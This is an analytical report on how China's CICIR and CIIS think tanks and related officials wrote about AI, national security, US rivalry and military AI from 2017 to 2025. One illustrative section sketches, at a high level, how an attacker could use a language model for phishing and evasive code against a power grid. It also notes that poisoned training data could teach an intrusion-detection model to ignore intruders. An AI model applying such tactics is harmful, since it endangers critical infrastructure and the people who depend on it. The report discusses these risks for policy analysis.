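# How two Chinese government think tanks, CICIR and CIIS, wrote about AI, 2017–2025

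## The two institutes, their journals and what their texts can show

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) and the China Institute of International Studies (CIIS) are state foreign-policy research institutes in Beijing. CICIR has ties to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, and CIIS is the research institute of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Between 2017 and 2025, researchers at both wrote about artificial intelligence as a national security problem, a field of rivalry with the United States, a military danger and a matter for international rules.

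Foreign analysts read these writings because China's leaders say little in public about their reasoning on AI, and the two institutes advise those leaders. How closely an article by an institute researcher reflects the government's view depends on what the institutes are, who writes in their journals, and what kind of text it is.

### Two institutes and their ministries

CICIR grew out of Communist Party intelligence work. *China's International Relations Think Tanks*, a 2002 survey by Shambaugh, traces CICIR's roots to the Party's wartime base at Yan'an and dates it as an institute from 1965. CICIR's own website gave its founding date as 1980, according to *Profile of MSS-Affiliated PRC Foreign Policy Think Tank CICIR* (2011) by the Open Source Center, a US government unit that analysed foreign media. The two dates probably mark different events, since Shambaugh writes that CICIR became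 an "open" unit that could deal with foreigners in 1980.

CICIR had more than 400 staff in Shambaugh's survey and 380 in the American profile nine years later, including about 150 research fellows both times. Its staff write reports on foreign countries and global issues, send them to "relevant government departments", take on commissioned projects, publish journals, host foreign visitors and teach graduate students.

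Sources disagree about how CICIR is tied to the Ministry of State Security. The Open Source Center calls it "affiliated with" the ministry and notes that Chinese media rarely mention the tie, although a magazine of the state news agency Xinhua did call CICIR "subordinate" in 2009. *China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR)*, a note on a translation site run by the Washington think tank CSIS, places it "under" the ministry. Alex Joske writes in *Spies and Lies* (2022) that CICIR is the ministry's 11th Bureau under a public name and that senior intelligence officers run it. Peter Mattis and Matthew Brazil also identify it as the 11th Bureau in *Chinese Communist Espionage* (2019). In the 1990s, a Hong Kong monthly called it the Eighth Bureau, and a rival magazine replied that the number belonged to a Party department that predated the ministry.

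Shambaugh describes CICIR as answering to both the ministry and the Party's Central Committee. According to him, it came under the new ministry in 1982 and moved back under the Central Committee in 1999, but the ministry continued to provide most of its funding. It mainly served the Foreign Affairs Leading Group, the Party's top foreign-policy body. A 2020 column in The Korea Times gives a similar account and adds that CICIR has its own channel to the top leadership, separate from the one other think tanks compete to use.

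Whether CICIR is a bureau of the Ministry of State Security matters to anyone who meets its researchers at a conference, because it bears on whether they are intelligence officers. There is little public evidence about personnel. Geng Huichang was president of CICIR from 1990 to 1993 and minister of state security from 2007, but the Open Source Center found no other senior official with a career in both places. The lack of other cases is weak evidence that researchers are not undercover officers, since undercover work would leave few traces in the press. The question matters less for reading CICIR's published work, because the institute serves the ministry and the Party leadership either way.

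After his advisers failed to predict the 1956 upheavals in Poland and Hungary, Mao Zedong had Premier Zhou Enlai set up CIIS to study world affairs. It closed during the Cultural Revolution, formally reopened in 1973 and stayed largely dormant until 1978. Lingua Sinica's *China Institute of International Studies* lists about 200 staff, usually led by a former ambassador, though a figure of about 100 also circulates. The foreign ministry rotates diplomats through the institute and uses it for "Track II" meetings, unofficial talks between experts that let governments try out ideas. In 2020 the ministry opened a centre there to study Xi Jinping's thinking on diplomacy.

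The two institutes divide their work roughly by time horizon. According to Shambaugh, CICIR's strength was current intelligence and quick analysis, much of it written ahead of leaders' foreign trips. CIIS works mainly on "medium and long-term policy issues", according to a profile from the Belt and Road studies network BRSN (2019). The profile lists eight research departments, seven for regions, the world economy or the United States and one for international strategy, but none for technology. CICIR had an institute working on information security as early as 2011, and by 2024 it had one for science, technology and cybersecurity. This may partly explain why CICIR's writing on AI is easier to find than CIIS's.

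MERICS's *Whispering advice, roaring praises* (2024), a study of Chinese think tanks from a Berlin institute, defines "official" think tanks as units inside Party or government bodies, such as the Development Research Center and the Policy Research Center. These have the most direct effect on policy but are also the most controlled places to do research. CICIR and CIIS, which are attached to ministries, may be closer to the separate class that MERICS calls "semi-official", but they are not independent either. Shambaugh found that practically every Chinese think tank on international relations works inside a ministry, Party or army hierarchy. Assessments of CICIR's influence differ. CSIS credits it with "significant influence" on leaders' thinking about foreign policy, whereas Shambaugh thought in 2002 that its influence had been waning since the mid-1990s while that of CIIS rose. He also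 warned that such influence is hard to measure. None of these judgements is specifically about AI.

### The journals

Each institute publishes a Chinese journal and an English one, and their titles are easy to confuse.

| Journal | Institute | Language | Started | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 现代国际关系 (*Xiandai guoji guanxi*) | CICIR | Chinese | 1981 | Monthly |
| *Contemporary International Relations* | CICIR | English | 1990 | Every two months |
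| 国际问题研究 (*Guoji wenti yanjiu*) | CIIS | Chinese | 1959 | Every two months |
| *China International Studies* | CIIS | English | 2005 | Every two months |

The two CICIR journals share a title in translation. The English one began as a single-page pamphlet, and its editors call it "policy-oriented", in a notice that Wanwei Xueshu's *《现代国际关系(英文版)》期刊信息* (2025) reprints. The founding dates of the two CIIS journals are easy to confuse. CSIS's *China International Studies* gives 1959, which fits the Chinese journal, and Yan's Russian-language history of Chinese periodicals on world affairs gives the same year for that journal. The English journal dates from December 2005, according to NCPSSD's *中国国际问题研究*, its entry in a Chinese social-science database.

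The same entry lists the Foreign Ministry as the journal's supervising body and CIIS as its sponsor. NCPSSD's matching entry for CICIR's English journal, *现代国际关系*, lists CICIR as sponsor but no ministry. The omission fits the general reticence about the Ministry of State Security, but it is weak evidence because catalogue entries can be incomplete.

Many of the people who write for the institutes' journals work elsewhere. The Open Source Center found that CICIR's own researchers wrote 26 percent of the articles in its Chinese journal from June 2009 to December 2010, while scholars from leading universities and other think tanks wrote 36 percent. In the English journal, CICIR staff wrote over half and foreigners 11 percent, and 43 percent of the articles were translations from other Chinese periodicals. These figures are old and cover only CICIR's journals, but CIIS also takes outside work.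 In a notice on the periodicals site eshukan, the editors of *China International Studies* advertise authors "at home and abroad". Writing "CICIR argues" on the basis of an article in its journal alone may therefore attribute the argument to the wrong source.

### Four kinds of text

Only government statements, such as Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 or a decision of the Party's Central Committee, commit the state. They are good evidence of the position China wants others to hold it to, but they reveal little about the reasoning behind it, because drafters leave out their doubts and the alternatives they rejected.

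Institute reports carry the institute's name, so its leaders have presumably approved the contents. It is harder to tell whose views a joint report expresses. CICIR and fourteen other organisations launched China Daily's *Research Report on Global AI Governance* (2024) in November of that year. Its headings include national sovereignty, "Balancing Development and Security", a "People-Centered Approach" and "Intelligence for Good". Judging by a summary from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, Xi's initiative had used nearly the same vocabulary thirteen months earlier. The report is therefore decent evidence that CICIR supports the official line, but it contains no sign that CICIR helped write it.

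Staff members also publish under their own names, where they have more room for individual argument. Li Yan, who heads CICIR's technology and cybersecurity institute, wrote one of five essays on AI governance that a legal scholar's blog lists in translation (Backer 2024). Han Liqun of CICIR wrote for the English-language site China-US Focus in August 2023. Yuan Sha of CIIS followed a year later, calling on China and the United States to work together to rein in AI. Shambaugh observed that think-tank staff gather information from foreigners, test ideas on them and occasionally deliver messages that cannot go through official channels. Yuan's appeal to American readers could be her own analysis, a message of this sort, or both, and the wording does not show which.

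In some signed articles, the researcher's voice is hard to tell from the Party's. The abstract of Chen Xiangyang's article on reforming national security work, published in CICIR's English journal, includes the line "All of us in the Party should never forget our original aspiration" (NAPSTIC, *现代国际关系(英文版)*). Such a line is evidence of what the Party expects its members to repeat, but it offers little evidence of Chen's own judgement.

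The institutes' journals also publish outsiders. The clearest case on AI is *Global AI Governance* (Cai 2025), a thirty-page article in that year's fourth issue of *China International Studies*. It presents China's approach to international AI rules as an alternative to the Western one. Cai Cuihong is a professor at Fudan, so it would be a mistake to cite the article as the view of CIIS. Its publication does show that editors working under the Foreign Ministry's supervision thought the argument fit for the journal they aim at foreign readers, which puts it within the range of acceptable opinion and perhaps near the middle. Cai also has ties to the official advisory world. Her institute at Fudan holds the title of key partner of the Foreign Ministry for policy studies from 2025 to 2027, and she is deputy director of the Fudan centre that summarises Xi's initiative.

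Shambaugh thought the journals could give advance notice of policy and called them "early warning indicators". His example was China's defence white paper of 2000. Its harsh criticism of the United States surprised many analysts, although civilian and military think tanks had been publishing the specifics for a year. This is a single case from 25 years ago. Shambaugh also recorded the reverse, with scholars having to justify policies the government had already adopted. This still happens. For example, the last 2025 issue of CICIR's English journal opens with an article by Fu Xiaoqiang, a long-serving CICIR researcher, that presents another of China's diplomatic initiatives as a route to a fairer world order.

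The date of a text matters because an argument published before an official statement may be part of the debate that produced it, while one published afterwards may be no more than commentary. The most useful texts are not public. Both institutes also write for internal circulation, and CICIR has classified channels too. The institutes may therefore have raised a worry about AI with the leadership even if it is missing from their journals.

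### The official dates, and a gap in the record

Four official steps outline the timeline of China's AI policy in this period. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan, which set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Foreign analysts still treat the plan as a starting point; *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by MIRI, an American institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, cites it alongside Xi's speeches. The Global AI Governance Initiative followed in October 2023. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Party's Central Committee that sets the direction of reform, called in its decision for a system of AI safety oversight. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization during the Shanghai AI conference. *全球人工智能治理的中国愿景* (Wang and Zhang, 2025) dates the conference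 to 26–29 July and says China used it to set out its position systematically. The timeline includes both domestic and foreign steps because national and international goals shape each other in China's AI policy, as LeidenAsiaCentre (2025) points out.

The AI writings named so far all date from August 2023 or later, at least six years after the 2017 plan. The search for texts did not cover the journals' back issues from 2017 to 2022, so the lack of examples from those years does not indicate how much the institutes wrote about AI then.

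### Anquan and the holistic view of national security

*Anquan* (安全) causes more trouble in translation than any other Chinese word in this literature. It means both "safety", or protection against accidents, as in food safety, and "security", or protection against adversaries, as in national security. English translators have to choose between the two, and their choices differ. Backer uses "security" in translating the title of Li Yan's essay, so the English title describes AI governance as balancing security and development. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report by Zeng, Wang and colleagues for the World Internet Conference, uses "safety" in its English title, and the Chinese text by Zeng and colleagues uses *anquan*.

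The official English version of the Third Plenum decision translates *anquan* as "safety". It refers to oversight systems "to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", which to a Western reader suggests testing models for dangerous behaviour. But the Chinese phrase, 人工智能安全监管制度, appears in the chapter on national security, right after a clause on cybersecurity, and "AI security supervision system" would be an equally faithful translation. The drafters probably felt no need to choose between the two meanings. A Chinese author who warns of AI *anquan* risks may mean a model that fails, a hacker who steals data, a foreign power that cuts off chip supplies or a chatbot that spreads forbidden opinions, and readers can tell which only from the examples in the text.

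Official doctrine encourages this breadth. Xi set out the "holistic view of national security" in April 2014 and named eleven fields it covers, including political, territorial, military, economic, cultural, technological, ecological and nuclear security. Political security, which in practice means the Party's hold on power, is the foundation of the rest. Under this doctrine, almost any effect of AI can count as a security matter. Job losses can fall under societal security, dependence on American chips under technological security, and generated text under political and cultural security.

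CICIR has a formal role in developing the doctrine. In April 2021 it opened a research centre devoted to the holistic view, with CICIR's then president, Yuan Peng, as secretary general. In a text from that year, the centre listed AI among the "new frontiers" from which threats are likely to come, along with the polar regions, the deep sea, the internet and outer space. It reasoned that these domains have no clear geographical borders and so fall outside the older idea of sovereignty.

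## AI as a national security problem

CICIR put AI on its 2021 list of "new frontiers" because AI lacks clear borders, but that gives officials little to act on. CICIR dealt with AI more closely in two 2024 texts, a short article by Li Yan and an essay from the office of its centre for the holistic view.

### Li Yan's two questions

In *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, Li (2024) asks why and how AI is connected to national security, and how a state can protect itself. In her abstract, she uses "sense of security" (安全感), which in everyday Chinese means feeling safe, to mean understanding that connection. She calls the practical work of protection "securitization" (安全化), and writes that it depends on designing and controlling a process. Its goal is capacity, meaning the ability to protect national security effectively in a particular field.

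Li thinks practice was ahead of scholarship. Work on AI security had made some progress, but researchers had not yet organised it or drawn general lessons from it, and there were few frameworks to offer guidance. Her five-page article appeared in a technical periodical from a research institute of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence electronics company. The journal suits her complaint, since its readers are probably more used to building systems than to debating doctrine.

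That year, the journal *World Economics and Politics* marked the tenth anniversary of Xi's doctrine by inviting six experts to write about it, including Li's CICIR colleague Yang Mingjie. Yang's title refers to the doctrine's "theoretical contribution" as seen from AI governance. It presents AI as a point in the doctrine's favour, whereas Li asks what national security theory can do for people who have to manage AI.

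Li's abstract offers no test for deciding when AI is *not* a national security matter. She asks why AI matters to national security, assuming that it does, and the holistic view is so broad that she is almost certain to find an answer. This is a weakness in a programme for building capacity, because staff and money are limited and someone has to choose which dangers to prepare for.

### Two meanings of "securitization"

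Readers who know "securitization" from Western international relations will probably misread Li's title. In that field, the term comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver who developed the idea in the 1990s. In their account, a person with authority declares that something threatens the survival of a state, a people or something else an audience values. If the audience accepts the claim, the speaker may use measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secrecy or emergency powers. The threat need not be real. Wæver generally preferred to see problems moved back into ordinary politics.

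In *Confrontation or Dialogue?*, Du (2019) used this method on American AI policy. Du, who teaches at Taiwan's National Defense University, sorted the wording of official US documents under headings such as "national interest", "national security" and "source of threat", and asked who the language was aimed at and what policy it served. Du then examined Germany, France and Japan to see whether friendly governments accepted the American account of the threat.

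Du calls all this 安全化, the same word Li uses for building capacity, so a Chinese reader cannot tell from the word alone which meaning an author intends. The English version of Li's abstract is also inconsistent, using "security" in one sentence and "securitization" in another.

Either kind of securitization can happen without the other. A ministry that trains hospital staff to recognise AI-written fraud, without anyone declaring an emergency, has securitized the problem only in Li's sense. If a leader persuades the public that foreign models threaten the nation's survival and then bans them, that is securitization in the Copenhagen sense, even if the hospitals are no safer than before.

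In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), Jinghan Zeng, a political scientist at Lancaster University, applied the Copenhagen meaning of securitization to official Chinese writing about AI. Zeng concluded that the central government was making AI a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. On this reading, security language helps to get AI built rather than to justify emergency powers. Li's article may be part of this process, since Li treats AI's place in national security as settled and asks technical readers to think about how to carry out the work.

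### An illustration: AI-aided cyberattack

Li's abstract names no particular threat, so the following example is not hers. An attacker who wants to cut off a city's electricity could use a language model to collect the names and habits of the grid company's staff and write a message that one of them mistakes for a supplier's. Once inside the network, the attacker could use AI to write code that suits the machines there and avoids detection.

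Fraudulent messages and sabotage are much older than language models, so Li's question about the connection to national security becomes a question of what AI has added. In *AI-Enabled Cyberspace Attacks*, Fang, Shi and colleagues (2021) separate existing threats that AI makes worse from new ones that it creates, and they trace the effects on political, economic, social and defence security. Their scenarios include deceiving staff with realistic fakes, targeting malicious code precisely and flooding a system with traffic without a human operator. They expected later attacks to adapt to their surroundings, cooperate with one another and evolve.

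In the electricity case, AI mainly makes an old threat worse by replacing skilled labour. This matters to a state because more people can attempt the attack. Scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao met in London in April 2026 and warned that non-state groups with limited technical ability could have some state-level methods of cyberattack within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

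The choice of a grid company as the target matters too. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has called the vulnerability of critical information infrastructure China's "biggest hidden risk" and warned of AI-driven "cognitive warfare", the manipulation of what people believe (Liu Zhen, South China Morning Post). Attackers may also get in through the company's own AI. In *AI*, a Beijing Review article, Lan (2025) explains a Ministry of State Security warning about data poisoning, in which attackers tamper with training data. If the company relies on a model to spot intruders, poisoned data could train it to ignore them.

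For Li, capacity is then a question of who has to do what, and in what order. The company must notice the intrusion and report it, somebody must connect it with similar reports from elsewhere, and an official must have the authority to order a disconnection. The official account of an April 2025 study session on AI held by the Politburo, the Party's top 24 officials, included a call for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. *AI Safety in China #20*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, describes this as one of the most specific discussions of safety mechanisms in a high-level Chinese document. It is also close to what Li means by a process, which becomes capacity when the staff who must carry it out, such as an engineer on a night shift, know whom to call.

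Fang and colleagues recommend testing AI tools against simulated opponents and sharing security data, both of which would help the grid company. They also recommend building capabilities equal to an attacker's, which is harder to count as simple protection. A tool that can break into a foreign grid strengthens the state that owns it but threatens everyone else, and it could be stolen.

### Before and after ChatGPT

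Fang and colleagues published in 2021, as did Jinghan Zeng, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Chinese engineers and officials had therefore connected AI with national security well before chatbots made the subject popular.

ChatGPT seems to have changed the urgency and audience of the warnings more than the dangers they listed. In an article on its public WeChat account, the Ministry of State Security used ChatGPT as its example when it warned that AI "may fundamentally change the existing national security landscape in the near future". Vanessa Cai of the South China Morning Post reported that the ministry listed data leaks, cyberattacks, data manipulation and effects on the economy and the military. Most of that list would have been familiar to readers of Fang and colleagues, but now an intelligence ministry was warning the public. None of these texts is by a CICIR researcher,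 so they show when official and technical writing changed, but not whether the institute's own thinking changed at the same time.

### The December 2024 essay

The office head of CICIR's Holistic View of National Security Research Center published an essay on AI in *Contemporary China and World* (当代中国与世界) in December 2024. An English summary in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* gives the writer's post but not a name, and later refers to "authors", so the essay may have had a co-author. The Party's Central Publicity Department approved the centre's opening, so the essay is a somewhat better guide to acceptable opinion in the security system than a researcher's article in a technical journal.

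The author calls AI the newest and most dynamic domain of national security and lists several kinds of risk. Attackers can feed a model inputs designed to make it fail, and nobody can fully explain why a model produces a given answer. People can use AI to make deepfakes or cyberweapons, and its spread can disrupt society. China may also develop AI more slowly than other countries. If American models worked better, China would have a security problem even if its own models worked as intended and nobody misused them.

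The essay rejects "development first, governance later", a phrase resembling "pollute first, clean up later", the familiar Chinese description of industrial growth at the environment's expense. Its author wants governance to start early and proceed alongside technological development. The essay proposes keeping AI from people who would misuse it in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields, making models easier to interpret, taking legal action over AI-driven cyberattacks, and involving several kinds of organisation in oversight. It also calls for a UN body. Because the Third Plenum put AI safety in its decision five months earlier, the author expects AI safety to be a "key area of work for the next five years".

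### Misuse and falling behind under one heading

The concept of national security can coherently cover both catastrophic misuse of AI and technological backwardness, just as food security covers both poisoned grain and famine. Problems arise when a remedy for one danger makes the other worse.

Several of the essay's remedies avoid this. Prosecuting people who attack hospitals places no burden on AI developers. Interpretability research may help them, because engineers who understand why a model fails can repair it. In these cases, the essay's claim that governance need not wait for development holds.

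Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven top leaders, made the general argument at Davos in January 2025. He compared safety to the brakes of a car on a highway, saying that a driver who cannot trust the brakes cannot accelerate with confidence. The comparison supports having safety measures, but it does less to answer the fear of falling behind, because a driver in a race loses places by braking.

When a company releases an open model, it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Others can then adopt and improve the model, which can help a country catch up, but they can also remove its safeguards, and the company cannot recall the copies. A government worried mainly about American dominance would want open models used everywhere, but if it worried mainly about biological weapons, it would want some models kept closed. Chinese developers saw this tension. In an April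 2025 report that Concordia AI summarised, Alibaba and a state standards institute suggested that licences for open AI models might need stricter limits on use than those for ordinary open-source software; such limits would do little to stop someone already planning a crime.

The essay calls for developing and governing AI at the same time but gives no order of priority for when the two conflict. Official doctrine does not obviously supply one either. In the table of contents of its May 2025 white paper on national security, the State Council puts political security first and promises a "dynamic balance" between development and security. Neither heading would help an official decide whether to delay a powerful model that had failed a test for help with nerve agents when a foreign competitor was about to release its own.

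Another effect, probably a larger one, is that the national security label no longer helps to decide between caution and growth when it covers both misuse and backwardness. If only misuse counted, a security official could use the label to argue for caution against an economic ministry that wanted growth. Once backwardness counts too, the ministry can also claim to be protecting the nation. The broad concept does make the same people consider both dangers, which is arguably better than having two agencies each guard against one, but those people still need a way to weigh one danger against the other.

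China's government seems to have put control first at some times and growth first at others. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe the two as competing imperatives whose balance has shifted in cycles since 2017 with China's view of its own technological and economic position. The Cybersecurity Law, as revised in October 2025, still pursues both. One new article supports AI research, data and computing power and also calls for better ethics guidelines and stronger risk monitoring, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. A general AI law, which could have imposed heavier duties on developers, was not a priority for the national legislature that year; its standing committee promised only more research on the subject. This is modest evidence that the government tends to choose growth when the two aims conflict, although legislatures delay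 laws for many reasons.

### A missing danger, and an ambiguous slogan

Concordia AI notes that the December essay does not explicitly discuss loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Its author accepts that scientific innovation could cause a catastrophe and repeats the official formula that AI should be "safe, reliable, and controllable".

Loss of control was not a taboo subject. In January 2025 a national cybersecurity standards committee included it in its plans for future standards, and a researcher at a state information security centre raised the same danger in a commentary on the committee's earlier framework. Li Yan herself warned of it later in 2025. The omission therefore probably reflects the author's priorities, or the habit of treating AI as a tool of hostile people and rival states.

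The word "controllable" is weak evidence of concern about runaway AI. In Chinese technology policy it often appears in the phrase 自主可控, "independent and controllable", which refers to technology that foreign suppliers cannot cut off. Fang and colleagues' article appeared in a series with that phrase in its title. Concordia AI reads the slogan as a hint of concern about loss of control when Chen Yixin uses it, but does not count it as an explicit discussion when the CICIR author does, and this more cautious reading suits both texts.

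### The minister's essay

Chen published a long essay on national security in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, on 15 April 2025. According to Concordia AI's summary, Chen gives AI one paragraph among passages on terrorism, espionage and Taiwan, but it is the only technology he names. He describes its growth as "explosive", expects it to change society and the distribution of world power, and calls for stronger risk assessment and prevention.

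Chen and the CICIR author agree that AI is transforming national security, that China's position relative to other countries is part of the problem, and that the state should act before harm occurs. They differ over why China might fall behind. The CICIR author lists slow development as a risk, whereas Chen blames advanced countries for maliciously blocking those trying to catch up. Chen offers nothing as specific as the CICIR author's proposals on weapons misuse and interpretability.

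In September 2025 he was still warning of foreign obstruction, calling the suppression of China's cyber technology industry and of its international cooperation the greatest external risk to the country's cybersecurity, according to Jiang (2025), in *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats*. His next *Qiushi* essay on the subject, in April 2026, presented military AI as a front in great-power rivalry, according to MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026).

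The minister's essay does not necessarily show CICIR's influence, although the institute has ties to his ministry and its author published four months before he did. Both writers could draw on the same Party documents, beginning with the Third Plenum decision. In February 2025 the Politburo classed AI risks under public security, alongside natural disasters and unsafe food, and a revised national emergency plan added AI to the risks that officials should monitor. Chen had already called for greater technological self-reliance in a 2024 *Qiushi* essay for the doctrine's tenth anniversary, which CSIS summarises, so he did not need to take the idea from CICIR's December essay. Ten days after Chen's 2025 essay, Xi combined the same concerns before the Politburo. Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) records his call for both superiority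 in AI and new efforts to monitor its risks.

Better evidence of influence would be an unusual proposal that appeared first in a CICIR text and then in one of the minister's, with no Party document in between. The CICIR text's recommendations on interpretability and on chemical and biological misuse are distinctive enough for this test, but Concordia AI's summary of Chen's essay contains neither.

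## Rivalry with the United States, military AI and strategic stability

In an autumn 2025 interview on US–China technology competition, Li Yan of CICIR named two global dangers: loss of control, which the December 2024 essay had not mentioned, and the possibility that rival powers will misjudge each other.

### Li Yan's case against Washington

According to Concordia AI's English summary, Li expects AI and other cyberspace technologies to bring "unprecedented uncertainty to the world". People may lose control of advanced self-learning systems. She notes that UN Secretary-General António Guterres has compared this risk to pandemics. Uncertainty about technology also makes great powers more likely to misjudge one another. Without working crisis-management arrangements, a misjudgement could grow into a confrontation that neither government can stop.

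Li writes that cognitive warfare has been part of American military planning since 2015, and she thinks AI models with an ideological slant now make such operations more far-reaching and subtle. In her account, the United States sees China's rise as a "tech war" and is containing China as it once contained the Soviet Union and Japan. She says it is loosening rules at home and conducting technology diplomacy with a small group of allies while shutting other countries out. She describes China's response as self-reliance, economic openness, global cooperation and supervision of risks.

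The warning about misjudgement doesn't depend on the charges against Washington. If governments misread each other because they can't tell what the other side's technology will do, Chinese secrecy is as dangerous as American secrecy, whoever started the rivalry. Li's two historical comparisons also support different conclusions. Japan was an American ally, so its case suggests that Washington resists economic challengers whatever their politics. The Soviet Union was a military opponent, so denying it technology had an obvious defensive purpose. Which comparison fits China depends partly on what its armed forces would do with the technology.

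### The American case and China's military AI

Jake Sullivan, who was President Joe Biden's national security adviser, describes technology as the central front of the rivalry in *The Tech High Ground* (2026). The Biden administration called its approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies that bear directly on national security. Fudan professor Cai Cuihong objects in an August 2026 article for the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance that the yard kept growing, as Washington added chips, chipmaking equipment, software and high-bandwidth memory.

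The controls seem to have had some of the intended effect. The German broadcaster DW credits them with preserving the American lead in computing power. In tests by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, Huawei's Ascend 910 chip reached 60 percent of the performance of Nvidia's older H100 at running finished models. Chinese chips did much worse at training new models, and Huawei could not make enough chips to make up the difference cheaply by linking more of them together.

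China's military plans strengthen the security argument for controls. Fei Su and Jingdong Yuan of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute surveyed Chinese writing on the subject for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, in *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023). They explain that China practises "military-civil fusion", the deliberate sharing of technology between companies and the armed forces. Xi Jinping has chaired a committee for it since January 2017. The New Generation AI Development Plan of that July listed command and decision-making, war simulation and defence equipment among the purposes civilian AI should serve. An American official who licenses a chip for a Chinese cloud company therefore can't be confident that the army won't benefit.

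The Chinese army's ambitions for AI are public. China's 2019 defence white paper refers to "intelligentised warfare", its term for war in which AI is used throughout weapons, intelligence and command. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the Central Military Commission's science and technology commission, predicted "a profound military revolution". Su and Yuan found Chinese analysts worried about a shortage of training data and dependence on American technology. They expected US chip restrictions to hurt China in the short term, but thought China would eventually overcome them. They also point out that the Chinese army has not tested its AI in a real war.

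None of this disproves Li's account of American motives. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the policy, describes a strategy of stopping China from reaching artificial general intelligence first by restricting its access to chips. "Tech war" is a reasonable name for that strategy. But a country that led in general AI would probably lead in military AI too, so it is hard to separate the wish to win the race from the wish to limit a military rival.

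Chinese experts don't reject export controls in principle. In 2022, Long Kun and his co-author Xu Nengwu recommended that countries with autonomous weapons restrict exports of them and of related technology. Su and Yuan identify Long as a People's Liberation Army (PLA) analyst. The dispute over export controls is about general-purpose goods such as chips, which hospitals and missile designers can both use.

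### Li Zheng's proposals for cooperation

Li Zheng, another CICIR researcher, has written about this rivalry for American readers on the China-US Focus site since at least January 2020. According to the site's summary, a top consideration in his article that month was avoiding the cost of "decoupling", the separation of the two countries' technology sectors.

Li (2023) turned to chatbots in *The Double-Edged Sword of AI*, five months after ChatGPT's release. He thought ChatGPT and GPT-4 differed from earlier AI in being widely used throughout society. AI could free people from repetitive work and speed up innovation, he wrote, but nobody would be immune from its social and security effects. One fear he reported, which he attributed to other people, was of the technology "getting out of control". A CICIR researcher had thus mentioned loss of control to foreign readers twenty months before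 the December 2024 essay.

Li (2024) made a fuller argument in *Navigating the Complex World of AI*, published in January, two months after Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco to start a government dialogue on AI. American officials hoped to treat AI like climate change and cybersecurity, where the two countries had argued fiercely but still cooperated in practice. Li doubted that AI would follow this precedent, and gave different reasons for the near, medium and long term.

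In the near term, governments see AI's benefits as large and its risks as secondary, and none can let itself fall behind. They are less willing to accept binding rules than they were on climate or cybercrime, so other countries will put little pressure on Beijing and Washington to cooperate. In the medium term, open-source development spreads the technology among scientists in many countries. Li expected this transnational elite to shape AI more directly than states or companies would, which makes risks harder to trace and agreements between governments insufficient. In the long term, a sudden breakthrough could surprise every regulator and turn AI against human society, eliminating the technology's benefits.

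The near-term reasoning has held up better than the medium-term forecast. Two years later, Li Yan described America's main AI science programme as the work of national laboratories and technology giants, not of a loose community of scientists.

In line with his time horizons, Li Zheng wanted the Chinese and US governments to discuss risks separately by period and level, concentrate on the most serious strategic risks and lead a global agenda for them. He also wanted joint research and more contact among engineers, academics and think tanks. In return, he said, the United States should stop depriving other countries of their right to develop AI, because export controls "simply cannot eliminate strategic risks".

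That last claim is true, but few defenders of the controls need to deny it. Denying China chips may still slow a military rival, even if it won't stop an American model from failing. Li makes a better argument when he warns that a divided technology world could leave some lines of development hidden from regulators and even from leading engineers. A government that cuts off a competitor also learns less about what the competitor is building.

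### The Manhattan Project comparison

On 24 November 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, which is meant to combine federal scientific data, the national laboratories' supercomputers and automated experiments in one platform for research with AI. Its targets include nuclear fusion, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors. The US government compared it to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Sixteen days later, Li Yan (2025) rejected the comparison in *America's Genesis Mission*.

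One of her reasons is that the Manhattan Project was a secret effort by wartime allies with one aim, whereas technology, talent and capital now cross borders and no country can monopolise them. Another is that the bomb needed a breakthrough on specific problems in physics and engineering, which a government could achieve by concentrating resources, while AI advances through repeated improvement of data, algorithms and computing power, and its value comes from use across society. She argues that nobody can predict AI's course, so a central platform that tries to direct discovery will probably miss much of it. She also doubts that the programme can be carried through, because Trump has cut federal research funding and has limited time in office, the power grid is ageing, and it is difficult to get agencies, universities and companies to share data. She concludes that the label is "little more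 than a political rallying point".

The argument about the technology is more convincing. The claim that technology moves freely is hard to reconcile with the fact, which she acknowledges, that China's access to advanced chips is restricted. Algorithms do cross borders easily, and she cites Chinese advances in them as proof that computing power isn't everything, but governments can block shipments of chips. Her objection to central direction would also apply to China, where a committee under Xi coordinates civilian and military technology.

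In this article, Li doesn't propose any cooperation with the United States or mention either of the dangers from her interview. She objects that a new Manhattan Project would be a poor way to win a contest she calls a "protracted war", not that it would encourage an arms race. This is closer to a June 2025 article she wrote with her CICIR colleague Fan Xiaoying, which China-US Focus summarized as holding that AI competition "boils down to development ability".

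After the 2025 World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, Li also wrote in Chinese for Huanqiu, the website of the Global Times newspaper. She praised the young Chinese technologists who had spoken at the conference for treating AI as a complex system that needs long-term investment and has to fit society's values, rather than as a way to make money fast. She presented the contest with the United States as one of innovation systems, talent policy and cultural soft power as well as technical strength.

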